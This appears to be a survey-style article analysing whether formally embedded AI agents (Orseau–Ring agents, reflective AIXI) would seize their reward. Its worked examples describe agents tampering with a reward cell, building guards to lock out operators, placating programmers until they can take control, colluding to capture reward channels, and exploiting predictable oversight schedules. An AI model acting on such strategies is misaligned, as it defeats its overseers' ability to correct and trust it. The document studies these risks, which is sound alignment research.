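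The equation for space-time embedded intelligence no longer contains actions and percepts. In the earlier model, an action was a pair of an ordinary move and a proposal for the next code, and an observation was a similar pair. Orseau and Ring noticed that the earlier equation never used the ordinary halves separately. Now a motor command is a few bits in the block that the world reads and responds to, and a camera image is a few bits that the world writes there. A reward, if there is one, is also just bits that the world writes.

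The second stage is space-time embedding, which removes the oracle. In the equation above, π*ₜ*(π′*ₜ*) is the probability that the code makes a certain proposal. If the world runs the code, that probability is a fact about the world like any other, so it belongs in ρ. The two sums then merge into one. Suppose the code proposes block X 90% of the time, and the world keeps a proposal intact 80% of the time and otherwise scrambles it into something else. X is then the next block 72% of the time, and the equation needs only that number. The result is

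$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\Big[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\Big], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{\tilde l}} V(\pi_1)$$

Here π<*ₜ* means all the blocks before step *t*, and π₁:*ₜ* means all the blocks through step *t*. The best agent, π\*, is the initial block with the highest value. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) rewrites the recursion as the expected sum, under ρ, of γ*ₜ* times utility over all steps.

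The probabilities ρ represent the beliefs of whoever chooses the program. Orseau and Ring suggest a mixture of all computable worlds that gives more weight to those that fit what people already know about the real world, but they would also accept an accurate model of the real world.

An earlier version of Orseau and Ring's definition capped the number of computing steps the agent could take per turn. The final version has no such cap, since the world's hardware determines how much computing happens between one step and the next. It does limit the length of the first program, written *l̃*, because nothing is known about the environment before the start and the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret this limit as the number of bits that programmers are ready to use. It applies only at launch, so the agent can grow past it later.

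### What the utility function depends on

Orseau and Ring warn that the symbol πₜ is misleading after the first few steps, because the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may blur or vanish. They suggest thinking of πₜ as a window onto part of the world. The designers can widen the window to the entire world, even though the first program must fit within its length limit. Utility can depend only on what the window shows.

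Suppose the window shows only the agent's own computer, and people signal approval by writing a number between 0 and 1 in one memory cell. If utility equals that number, it doesn't matter whether a person or the program wrote it. The best program gets the cell to 1 and keeps it there, so the prediction about AIXI also applies here, including the motive to guard the channel.

An agent outside its environment also has a motive to seize its reward, as in Cohen's example of the paper and the camera. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that designers can't fix this within a framework where goals concern what the agent observes. Space-time embedding removes that restriction, but designers can still choose goals based on observations.

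Leuenberger puts the reward inside the agent by defining utility as the pleasure minus the suffering in the agent's brain at each moment. He doesn't ask which brain would be best by this measure, but the equation favours one that remains in bliss for as long as possible, whatever happens around it. He also simplifies the utility function so that it depends only on the present state, which removes a possible safeguard against tampering. In Orseau and Ring's version, utility depends on the whole history of the window, so designers could count a 1 in the reward cell only if the history shows a person writing it. A utility function that depends only on the present state can't distinguish that 1 from a forged one.

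Orseau and Ring's own examples have no reward. They imagine the world as a cellular automaton such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells are live or dead and change by fixed rules. The first program is a square of cells. In one example, utility is 1 while a critical part of the agent keeps a particular pattern, which they call its heart, and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may destroy the heart, so the agent must find ways to avoid them.

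An agent with this utility function has no signal to falsify, because its goal is the pattern itself. It has a strong reason to protect the pattern, but it need not be intelligent. If no gliders ever come, a heart that does nothing gets a perfect score.

In the other example, utility grows with the number of live cells in the entire grid. Gathering resources is the goal, and protecting anything matters only when it helps more cells live. The best program would fill the grid as fast as the rules allow.

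In the Game of Life, influence spreads by at most one cell per step in each direction, because each cell's next state depends only on itself and its eight neighbours. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the game to illustrate this local dependence, which it calls uniform locality. A program that starts as a square of 100 by 100 cells can affect at most 2,100 by 2,100 cells, or about 4.4 million, after 1,000 steps. The same limit protects a heart, since a glider 500 cells away needs at least 500 steps to reach it.

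| Utility depends on | Does the best program falsify a signal? | What does it guard? | Does it gather resources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward cell | Yes | The cell and whatever keeps it at 1 | If they make the cell safer |
| The heart pattern | There is none to falsify | The pattern | If they make the pattern safer |
| All live cells | There is none to falsify | Whatever helps the cells to spread | Yes, since they are the goal |

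### Three programs and a reward cell

The reward cell is the case closest to AIXI, and even there the best program need not tamper. Let the weight of step *t* be (1 − *g*)*g*^(*t*−1), where *g* is between 0 and 1. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the same weights, which add up to 1, so a program's value is a weighted average of the cell's readings. A higher *g* means that the distant future counts for more. Suppose the programmers have three candidates:

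- Program A does the task, and the cell reads 0.5 at every step.
- Program B spends step 1 breaking into the cell, which reads 0 meanwhile and 1 from step 2. Before each later step, there is a 20% chance that the operators reset the cell to 0 for good.
- Program C spends steps 1 and 2 building a guard that keeps the operators out. The cell reads 0 during that time and 1 from step 3 onwards.

A's value is 0.5 for any *g*. For B, the cell still reads 1 at step *t* with probability 0.8^(*t*−2), and for C, it reads 1 at every step after the second. Summing the weights gives

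$$V(B) = \sum_{t \ge 2} (1-g)\,g^{t-1}\,0.8^{\,t-2} = \frac{(1-g)\,g}{1 - 0.8g}, \qquad V(C) = \sum_{t \ge 3} (1-g)\,g^{t-1} = g^2$$

| Program | Value at *g* = 0.9 | Value at *g* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A: does the task | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B: tampers at once | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| C: builds a guard, then tampers | 0.81 | 0.25 |

The best choice is C for far-sighted programmers and A for short-sighted ones. It switches when *g*² passes 0.5, at a *g* of about 0.71. Kim and Lee define an effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining weights add up to less than some small amount. If that amount is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps at *g* = 0.9 and only 7 at *g* = 0.5. Going two steps without reward to get a guard is a large loss over a 7-step horizon.

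B loses to A at every value of *g*, because a 20% chance of a reset is too high for unguarded tampering to be worthwhile. At *g* = 0.9, B beats A only if the operators' chance of resetting the cell is below about 9% per step, and beats C only if it is below about 1.2%. So if operators are even moderately alert, a reward-cell agent either protects its channel or leaves it alone. Making the operators more alert does not help against C, because its guard keeps them out.

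C's advantage rests on the assumption that the guard works. If building it might fail and leave the cell at 0 forever, C still beats A at *g* = 0.9 as long as the chance of failure is below about 38%. If no program that can build a guard fits within the length limit, the programmers can choose only between A and B, and A wins.

Now let utility be the share of the task done at each step, with a window wide enough to show the task itself. A does half of the task at every step, so its value is still 0.5. B and C never do any of it, so both are worth 0, whatever number they put in the cell. This is similar to Hibbard's goals, which are about the agent's model of the world, except that here utility is a function of the world itself.

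Changing the utility removes the reason to tamper but not the reason to gather resources. Suppose program D spends two steps collecting extra energy and machinery and then does 90% of the task at every step. At *g* = 0.9, D is worth 0.81 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is more than A is worth.

The heart utility encourages protection at shorter horizons than the reward cell does. Suppose a glider has a 20% chance of destroying the heart before each step after the first, and two steps of work build a perfect shield. At *g* = 0.5, an unshielded heart is worth 0.83. One that builds the shield is worth 0.90, because its only risk comes before step 2. C would not be worth launching at that *g* because it earns nothing while it builds, whereas the heart earns full utility while it builds the shield.

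### Programmers make the choice

In AIXI's formula, the agent searches for the best action at every step, whereas in Orseau and Ring's equation, the search is for the best initial program and happens before anything runs. They write that only the process that defines this program, such as its programmers, makes a genuine choice. After that, the world computes whatever follows from the program's bits.

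The winning program therefore need not represent the utility function. C could be a fixed script that builds a wall, writes a 1 and stops. It would have no concept of reward and no goal in its code, but it would still seize the cell, because the programmers ranked programs by the number in the cell and C came first.

A programmer who cared about the task itself would have no reason to use that ranking. The danger is that the cell is easier to define than the task. The Game of Life examples avoid this problem because the utility concerns cells and the world is made of cells. Soares considers a goal of producing diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To score a world, the designers must find the atoms in their best model of it, which may be based on quantum mechanics and have no part labelled "atom". Soares calls this the ontological identification problem and says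 it remains open. Orseau and Ring's equation works with any utility function but does not show how to write one.

Ranking programs by the task doesn't rule out reward seizure either, because a program can have goals of its own. Suppose program E is a reward learner that does 70% of the task at every step for ten steps while it looks for a way to secure its own reward signal, then seizes the signal and stops working. E's value is then 0.7 × (1 − *g*¹⁰). This is 0.46 at *g* = 0.9, so the programmers prefer A, but they prefer E at any *g* below about 0.88. The equation counts E's seizure as lost work, so programmers who look far enough ahead and know how E will behave will reject it. Soares describes agents like this, which would placate their programmers while searching for a decisive advantage over them.

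Choosing the program from outside also avoids a problem of self-reference. An embedded agent's computation changes the world, so to predict the consequences of its actions, it must also account for the consequences of making that prediction. Orseau and Ring consider only what each program would achieve if the world ran it. The best program may reason about itself as much as improves its results, or not at all.

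This method handles the Heating Up game by comparing programs. In the game, a box of ten prizes destroys itself if the agent runs too hot. One program takes a single prize at once, for 1 point. Another computes the code to open the box at full speed, overheats and gets 0. A third computes in short bursts to stay cool, and gets 10 points later. If each step of delay reduces the value by 1%, the third program is best as long as it finishes within 229 steps. Soares says that Hutter's framework can't express this game, because the heat depends on how the agent computes its action.

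The problem returns if the agent has to make the choice. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that uses a framework like Orseau and Ring's to pick its own next version. The agent follows a default plan unless it finds a proof that an alternative is at least as good. To approve a successor that works the same way, it must trust that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a mathematical theory that includes the claim that everything it proves is true can prove any statement. So if the agent and its successor use the same theory, this trust makes the agent's own proofs unreliable.

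An agent that trusts its successors' proofs too much also runs into the procrastination paradox. Suppose its goal is for someone to press a button at some point. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its successor will either press the button or find a proof that a later successor will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the agent does nothing. Every successor reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

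An agent that doesn't trust its own theory can't approve even harmless rewrites of itself. Giving each successor a weaker theory than the last partly solves this, but an agent that starts seven levels up can rewrite itself only seven times. Fallenstein found a better solution, an endless sequence of theories in which each can prove that the next is correct about a limited class of statements. Claims about discounted utility fall into that class if the utilities and weights are computable.

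An agent that requires proof before it improves itself might be hindered most after it has seized control of its reward. It may need to keep improving its defense of the reward cell against ingenious operators, but it might be unable to approve the improvements. This is conjecture, and it doesn't apply to an agent that accepts good evidence instead of proof.

### No reward learner is best everywhere

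Orseau and Ring also point out that when the environment contains the agent's code, no reward learner does as well as every other one in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that checks the code it contains and at every step gives a reward of 0 if the code is that agent's and 1 otherwise.

Learners outside their environment can have much stronger guarantees. Kim and Lee define an agent that predicts its future reward from each available action and takes the action with the highest prediction, apart from occasional random moves. They prove that in every environment in its class, the agent's expected reward eventually stays within a chosen small margin of the best possible. The proof requires a grain of truth, here meaning that the agent's candidate predictors include the correct one. In their setting the environment receives only actions, so two programs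 that act alike get the same rewards. In Orseau and Ring's hostile world, adding one useless line to an agent's code can change its reward from 0 forever to 1 forever.

The usual measure of intelligence is also Cartesian. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still defines universal intelligence as expected total reward averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones, and gives AIXI as its upper bound. Such an average can have a highest-scoring agent even when environments can read an agent's code, because the environments that single out one program get only part of the weight. Which agent scores highest depends on how much weight each of those environments has. Similarly, whether seizing a reward is the best policy in the embedded setting depends on ρ.

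### Is the equation a theory of anything?

Several critics object that the framework depends entirely on ρ, which it doesn't specify. Hibbard says in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the framework is elegant and can express any way of embedding an agent because it assumes so little. But it offers no way to calculate ρ, so he concludes that it can't be the basis for solving the problems of embedded agents. Soares similarly argues that the equation describes the problem facing people who build an embedded agent, and that they must supply a ρ that already contains their beliefs about the world. It therefore sheds little light on how an agent inside the world could learn what the world is like.

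Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence because it "makes so few assumptions". Wyeth has since explained in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that he does not expect an easy answer, because a complete theory of agents with limited computing power would have to be something like an optimal program for one's own physical machine. π\* is nearly that, and even an approximate solution would seem to solve AI in practice.

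Orseau and Ring concede some of this. They write that "we greatly lack insight" into ρ, and that for narrow AI their framework may be a step backwards, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations. Orseau answered the other criticisms in a conversation with Muehlhauser. Some people worried that such a general framework loses the essence of agency, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied that the framework can describe even a stone, as something that ignores its inputs and always gives the same output, and that agents don't have clear boundaries in the real world either. A future system might copy itself and split into parts on many computers and robots, making it hard to say which was the agent. He said people should "blame the real world" if the framework was hard to use, because he and Ring had wanted it to be closer to reality rather than to have simple proofs.

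The critics are right that the equation predicts nothing until someone fills in ρ and *u*. In the three-program example, C won because a 20% chance of a reset and a working guard were assumed. The framework doesn't specify whether operators are that alert or whether such a guard is possible, which is what people dispute about real systems. Orseau's defence is stronger for the narrower question of reward. The equation shows that being embedded doesn't by itself make an agent seize its reward or stop it from doing so. It also turns a vague dispute about what agents want into questions about a window, a horizon and what the agent gives up for a guard.

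Lewandowski and colleagues supply some of the structure that the critics miss. Their embedded agent is an automaton inside a world that can run any computation, with a definite set of cells for its inputs, outputs and internal state. They prove that if the surroundings can affect the internal state only through the inputs, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent interacting with a partly observable environment. The Cartesian picture is therefore accurate for an embedded agent that meets this condition.

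External reward is optional in their model, and they propose an internal objective called interactivity. It is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour, measured by the length of the shortest program that would produce it, minus the complexity that remains once its past behaviour is known. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but follows from what it has already done. Holding a reward cell at 1 and repeating the same action forever would score close to 0, because a very short program describes that behaviour with or without the past.

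Interactivity has its own form of self-stimulation, however. Lewandowski and colleagues tested interactivity on networks that observed only their own actions. A deep linear network kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave, while a network with nonlinear units did not. An agent can thus pursue this objective with no outside world. They also prove that an agent's finite capacity limits its interactivity, and in their tests wider and especially deeper linear networks scored higher. An agent that could enlarge its own memory might then have a reason to take over more of its surroundings, though they did not study such agents.

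## Does an AIXI built on a reflective oracle still seize its reward?

Orseau and Ring's equation puts the whole agent into the world but leaves its designers to supply the beliefs. Another line of work keeps AIXI's own way of forming beliefs and its separate channels for actions and percepts, and fixes one defect, which is that AIXI cannot conceive of an agent as capable as itself. Because of this limit, whoever guards the reward is weaker than AIXI in every world it considers. A reflective oracle removes the limit, which makes it possible to check how much of the reward-seizure argument depends on the agent being stronger than the guard.

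### Why AIXI cannot believe in its equal

No ordinary program can compute AIXI's choices, and *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI is not even limit-computable. A quantity is limit-computable if some program can print an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, though nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Only a version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best expected reward is limit-computable. Since AIXI's candidate worlds are all computable, they cannot contain another AIXI, only a cruder, computable imitation of it.

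Extra computing power isn't enough to let two agents predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. Suppose both players are programs with unlimited time, and each has the other's code. If each runs the other's code to predict its choice, they simulate each other forever. Accurate predictions would also lead to a contradiction, because the player who was going to lose would foresee it and switch, and the other would foresee the switch. A halting oracle, a device that reveals whether an ordinary program ever finishes, doesn't help because it gives no answers about programs that use a halting oracle themselves.

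### How a reflective oracle avoids contradiction

A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Each query has three parts: a program *T*, a history *x* for the program to read, and a threshold *p* between 0 and 1. The query asks whether *T*, given *x*, outputs 1 with a probability greater than *p*. The oracle *O* returns 1 for yes and 0 for no, under two rules:

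$$P(T(x)=1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=1, \qquad\quad P(T(x)=0) > 1-p \;\Rightarrow\; O(T,x,p)=0$$

If *T* always finishes, the oracle may answer at random only when the probability is exactly *p*. It has more freedom if *T* sometimes runs forever. Suppose *T* outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition that makes the oracle switch from yes to no at a single point between 0.3 and 0.5. In effect, the oracle divides the missing 0.2 between the two outputs.

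The random answers prevent contradictions like the liar paradox. For example, a program might ask the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the correct answer would be no. If it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so the correct answer would be yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability *y*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *y*. The oracle may answer at random only if this equals the threshold of 1/2, so *y* must be 1/2. With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives *y* = 0.7. Every reflective oracle must use these odds.

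A program can also use the oracle to measure another program's output probability without running it. It asks whether the probability is above 0.5, then asks about 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. Ten queries narrow the probability to within a thousandth. Two programs can measure each other this way without simulating each other forever.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that reflective oracles exist. Any assignment of answer probabilities to all possible queries determines how often each program outputs 1, and those frequencies determine which assignments the rules permit. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment is among those it permits.

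That proof doesn't show how to find an oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a search that finds one. At stage *k*, the search keeps a table of rounded answer probabilities for the first *k* queries. It runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps and checks that the table breaks no rule so far. If it can't extend a table, it goes back and tries another. Each entry eventually settles, so the search yields a limit-computable reflective oracle. The paper also shows that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers give too little information.

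### An agent no harder to compute than its worlds

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applies the oracle to AIXI. Reflective AIXI considers every world that a program with access to the oracle can simulate. It can itself run as such a program, so some of these worlds contain other reflective AIXIs.

The agent chooses between two actions with a single oracle query. Suppose working is worth 0.6 to the agent and tampering 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. A helper program outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.6, and the agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. The answer is yes, so the agent works. If the values were 0.4 and 0.6, the probability would be 0.4 and the agent would tamper. If they were equal, the oracle could answer at random, and either action would be optimal. An ordinary program that computed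 the two values more and more precisely could not handle the equal case, because it would never determine whether they were exactly the same.

| | How hard it is to compute |
|---|---|
| A world that AIXI considers | An ordinary program can simulate it |
| AIXI | Not limit-computable |
| A slightly suboptimal AIXI | Limit-computable |
| A world that reflective AIXI considers | Limit-computable, with a suitable oracle |
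| Reflective AIXI | Limit-computable, with the same oracle |

Putting the agent and its worlds on the same level solves the grain of truth problem, an old difficulty in game theory. Players who learn about each other need beliefs that give positive probability to what the others actually do. But a player's best reply to a set of strategies often lies outside that set, so players whose beliefs cover only those strategies give it no probability.

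Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. One set of strategies consists of those that cooperate until a certain step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. This is no longer true if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. The set of all strategies that programs can compute with a shared reflective oracle avoids this problem because it contains every computable strategy and the best replies to beliefs spread over the whole set.

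### What carries over to reward

The papers that develop reflective AIXI do not discuss wireheading, so the answer has to be inferred from the agent's definition. Leike and colleagues keep the reward in the percept as a number between 0 and 1, and the agent still maximises a weighted sum of these rewards. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the larger class of worlds contains every computable environment that always returns a percept. This includes worlds with a delusion box, provided the task is computable and the box cuts off any program that runs too long.

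Ring and Orseau's wireheading inequality therefore applies unchanged, so the agent uses the box by the time its confidence in the box exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the reward from honest work. The derivation uses only this confidence, *r*, and the fact that the agent maximises reward, so the number of other worlds the agent considers does not matter.

The extra worlds can change when the agent reaches the threshold. Suppose ordinary AIXI, earning 0.5 per step, gives probability 0.70 to worlds with a box. This exceeds the 0.67 threshold, so it wireheads. If reflective AIXI has the same beliefs except that it gives a tenth of its probability to new worlds without a box, its confidence in the box is 0.63. The inequality then no longer guarantees that it will wirehead, though it may still do so. If the new worlds also contain boxes, its confidence could rise.

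*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* states the conclusion about ordinary AIXI more strongly, attributing to Ring and Orseau the finding that AIXI undergoes an "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". Ring and Orseau's argument supports this for an agent that becomes confident enough in a delusion box, and the same condition applies to reflective AIXI.

Cohen and colleagues' argument about the source of reward also applies to reflective AIXI, though the agent's larger hypothesis class makes this a harder test. Unlike ordinary AIXI, reflective AIXI can consider the hypothesis that its reward reflects the judgement of an overseer as intelligent as itself, which seems closer to what designers would want it to believe. But if the agent covers the camera with a sheet of paper showing 1, and receives 1 while the overseer disapproves, it can rule out that hypothesis.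 Its observations remain consistent with the hypothesis that reward is whatever reaches the camera.

Reflective AIXI wireheads because it inherits AIXI's goal of maximising reward. The oracle has no connection with reward. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's agent uses the same kind of query to maximise a utility defined on outcomes in the world, which could include completing the task.

### The boundary that remains

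The oracle removes the gap in computing power between the agent and its environment, but not the boundary between them. In Leike and colleagues' definition, actions are "only contextual", meaning that each world-program receives them as inputs rather than generating them. The agent's formula still maximizes over actions at every future step. Wyeth noted in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that corruption of an agent's source code seems to have more to do with side channels than with limits on computation, and a reflective oracle does not remove side channels.

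Reflective AIXI can therefore predict that an anvil will crush another reflective AIXI, but it can't predict its own destruction by one. A world-program can contain a second reflective AIXI, use the oracle to run it, and end its actions after the anvil falls. The program can't end the planning agent's actions, because they come from outside the program. Like ordinary AIXI, reflective AIXI would keep going back into a radioactive room, expecting to choose correctly next time.

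Reflective AIXI also lacks the estimate of its own death that Martin and colleagues found in ordinary AIXI. That estimate is the probability that goes missing when a program stops printing percepts, and the oracle fills the gap with percepts of its own. If a world-program stops printing at step 100, one oracle might complete it with rewards of 1, and another with rewards of 0. Because no probability is missing, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers the value of every policy equally and doesn't change the agent's choices. Designers therefore can't make this agent suicidal by shifting its rewards, although they can do so with ordinary AIXI.

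Wyeth and Hutter nonetheless call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach to embeddedness. They are referring to how the oracle solves the difficulty of learning in a world that contains computations as hard as the agent's own. They consider the approach's reliance on unlimited computing power its one serious limitation. But the remaining boundary between agent and environment is at least as serious a limitation when asking whether the agent would guard its hardware.

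### An overseer of equal power

The largest change is in how the agent treats whoever guards its reward. Ordinary AIXI treats an overseer as part of its environment, a program to predict and exploit. When the overseer is also a reflective AIXI, or any other program with the same oracle, the two are playing a game. In an invented example, the agent either works or tries to seize its reward, and the overseer either trusts it or watches it. They choose at the same time and play once.

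| | Overseer trusts | Overseer watches |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | Agent 0.6, overseer 1 | Agent 0.6, overseer 0.9 |
| Agent seizes | Agent 1, overseer 0 | Agent 0, overseer 0.5 |

Watching lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.1 if the agent works and raises it by 0.5 if the agent seizes. No pair of definite choices is stable. If the overseer trusts, the agent should seize, but then the overseer should watch. If the overseer watches, the agent should work, but then the overseer should trust.

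In the Nash equilibrium, both players randomize and neither could gain by changing strategy. Let *t* be the probability that the overseer trusts and *s* the probability that the agent seizes. Seizing is worth *t* to the agent and working is worth 0.6, so the agent is indifferent when *t* = 0.6. The overseer gets 1 − *s* from trusting and 0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s* from watching. These are equal when 0.1 = 0.6*s*, so *s* = 1/6. The agent therefore attempts a seizure in one in six games and succeeds in one in ten games overall.

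The randomness comes from the oracle. Each player asks it once which of its two actions has the higher value, and follows the answer. Suppose the oracle's answers made the agent seize with probability 0.3. Watching would then be worth 0.78 to the overseer and trusting only 0.70, so the oracle would have to answer "watch" every time. Seizing would then be worth 0 to the agent, so the oracle would have to answer "work" every time, which contradicts the 0.3. Only the probabilities 1/6 and 0.6 together satisfy the oracle's rules. Fallenstein and colleagues prove in general that such players are in equilibrium exactly when the oracle follows its rules on their queries.

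The agent's probability of seizing, *s*, depends on the overseer's payoffs, not the agent's. If watching an honest agent reduced the overseer's payoff by 0.01 instead of 0.1, *s* would fall to about 2%. If the designers instead raised the reward for honest work from 0.6 to 0.9, *s* would stay at 1/6. The higher reward would make seizing less attractive, but the overseer would respond by watching less and trusting the agent 90% of the time, so successful seizures would rise from 10% to 15%.

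An overseer that could commit to a probability of watching would do better. If it committed to 41% and the agent knew this, seizing would be worth 0.59 and the agent would always work. The overseer would average about 0.96, compared with 0.83 in equilibrium. In equilibrium, the agent sometimes seizes because if the overseer were certain that the agent would work, it would stop watching.

A weaker overseer can't stop the agent from seizing its reward by watching on a predictable schedule. Suppose the agent and overseer meet every day, the overseer restores the reward channel overnight, and it watches two days out of every five in a fixed pattern. An agent that has learned the pattern works on the watched days and seizes its reward on the other three, averaging 0.84 per day. Ordinary AIXI would do the same. An overseer with a fair source of random numbers could avoid this without an oracle,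 since both kinds of AIXI can learn a coin's odds but can't predict its next toss.

A permanent takeover is better modeled as a battle than as an inspection. Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and the agent then receives a reward of 1 per step forever if it succeeds and 0 forever if it fails. The agent should attack when *q* is greater than its honest reward per step. An agent earning 0.6 would attack a much weaker overseer, against which *q* might be 0.99, but not an equal, against which *q* might be 0.5.

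An equal opponent could also give the agent more reason to gather resources. If extra energy and machinery raised its chance of success, *q*, from 0.5 to 0.8, an agent earning 0.6 would find the attack worthwhile. An agent that already had a 99% chance would gain much less from the extra resources. The overseer has the same reason to prepare. Reflective AIXI's definition doesn't determine who would win such a race, so whether the agent would seize its reward is conjecture.

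### Many oracles, many agents

The overseer game has only one equilibrium, so every reflective oracle gives the same answer, but other games have several. Cohen guessed that two advanced agents would cooperate to secure both their rewards and leave people out. To model this, suppose that two reflective AIXIs can each work for a reward of 0.6 or join a plot to capture both reward channels. Each gets 1 if both join, and an agent that joins alone gets 0.

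This game has three equilibria: both agents work, both join, or each joins with probability 0.6. In the third, joining is worth 0.6, the same as working, and the plot succeeds 36% of the time. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that for every equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle produces it. Agents with the same code and the same goal therefore seize their rewards together under one oracle and work honestly under another, so the definition of reflective AIXI neither implies nor contradicts Cohen's guess.

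"Reflective AIXI" is therefore a family of agents, one for each oracle. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution over sequences, however hard to compute, is computable with some reflective oracle. They leave open whether some oracles are more natural than others. Wyeth suggests in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that an agent playing against copies of itself should use a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but had not yet studied this. A cooperative oracle could be worse for outsiders, since the plot is the kind of cooperation it might favour.

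These results also assume that the players share an oracle. If one plotter's oracle predicts that both will join and the other's predicts that both will work, the first joins alone and gets 0, although each has replied correctly to the opponent its own oracle predicts. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for separate agents. They speculate that it may suit partly cooperative groups, such as members of a common culture. In their 2015 slides, Fallenstein and colleagues state that the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles, and that real systems will need uncertainty about mathematical facts when they predict one another. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes computable versions that answer questions about programs with short running times, which would bring the idea closer to machines that someone could build.

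A person watching a reward channel is also unlikely to be as capable as the agent. Reflective AIXI would treat a weaker overseer like any other computable part of the world, so the equilibrium gives no protection and the argument about ordinary AIXI applies again.

### Which agents reach an equilibrium

The equilibria above apply to agents that know the game and each other's strategies. The guarantees are weaker for agents that have to learn, and they depend on how those agents learn.

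| Agent | What it knows at the start | What Leike, Wyeth and their colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|
| Informed | The game and the other players' strategies | An equilibrium exists in which every player's strategy is the best reply |
| Bayes-optimal, in a repeated game | The game, but not the other players' strategies | Play eventually comes close to that of an approximate equilibrium |
| Bayes-optimal, in an unknown game | Neither | Some beliefs keep the players from ever reaching one |
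| Thompson sampling | Neither | Each player's strategy is almost certainly close to a best reply in the long run |

The result for repeated games builds on a 1993 theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. Wyeth and colleagues supply the grain of truth that the theorem needs, and say that Leike and colleagues had suggested this application without fully proving it. The theorem also requires each player to know its own payoffs and see the other's action after every round, so a repeated overseer game fits if the overseer always finds out afterwards whether the agent seized its reward. If both players care almost only about the current round, their play should approach the one-in-six and 60% figures from the single game.

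This depends on exact ties, which the economists Dean Foster and Peyton Young objected to in 2001. Rational players choose at random only when two actions have exactly the same value. If the payoffs change by tiny random amounts, exact ties almost never happen, and the players can't both act rationally and learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting allows only a countable set of strategies, not arbitrary changes. The oracle also decides how to complete programs that never finish, which gives it enough influence over the players' beliefs to make two values exactly equal. The reply is mathematically sound, but it relies on the oracle tuning both players' beliefs to produce exact ties, so it is weak evidence that a real agent would seize its reward one time in six.

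When the agents don't know the game, bad initial beliefs can stop them from learning at all. Leike and colleagues give an example in repeated matching pennies, where one player always repeats heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. They average rewards of 2/3 and 1/3, and either could win every round by changing its play. But each believes that any change will almost certainly bring a reward of 0 forever, so neither tries one. Both have a grain of truth, meaning that their beliefs give the true situation some positive probability, but that probability is too small to make experimenting worthwhile.

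Like ordinary AIXI, reflective AIXI leaves the camera alone if it suspects strongly enough that tampering is a trap. If it is instead 99% sure that leaving the camera alone will bring a reward of 0 forever, it tampers on the first step. If tampering works, its rewards give it no reason to stop. The oracle doesn't determine which belief the agent starts with, so reflective AIXI's behaviour towards its reward channel depends on its prior as much as ordinary AIXI's does.

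Thompson sampling overcomes such beliefs by experimenting. The agent draws one world at random, in proportion to its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that world until the steps that carry most of the weight in its future rewards have passed. Then it draws again. Suppose it earns 0.9 per step and gives probability 0.01 to a world where tampering yields a reward of 1 per step forever, and 0.05 to a world where tampering yields 0 forever. A Bayes-optimal agent would leave the channel alone, because the expected loss from tampering far exceeds the expected gain. The Thompson sampler tampers whenever it draws the first world. If its beliefs stay the same until it tries, it has a 63% chance of having tampered after 100 draws. The agent with the strongest guarantee of learning is therefore also the one most likely to tamper when it expects tampering to lower its reward.

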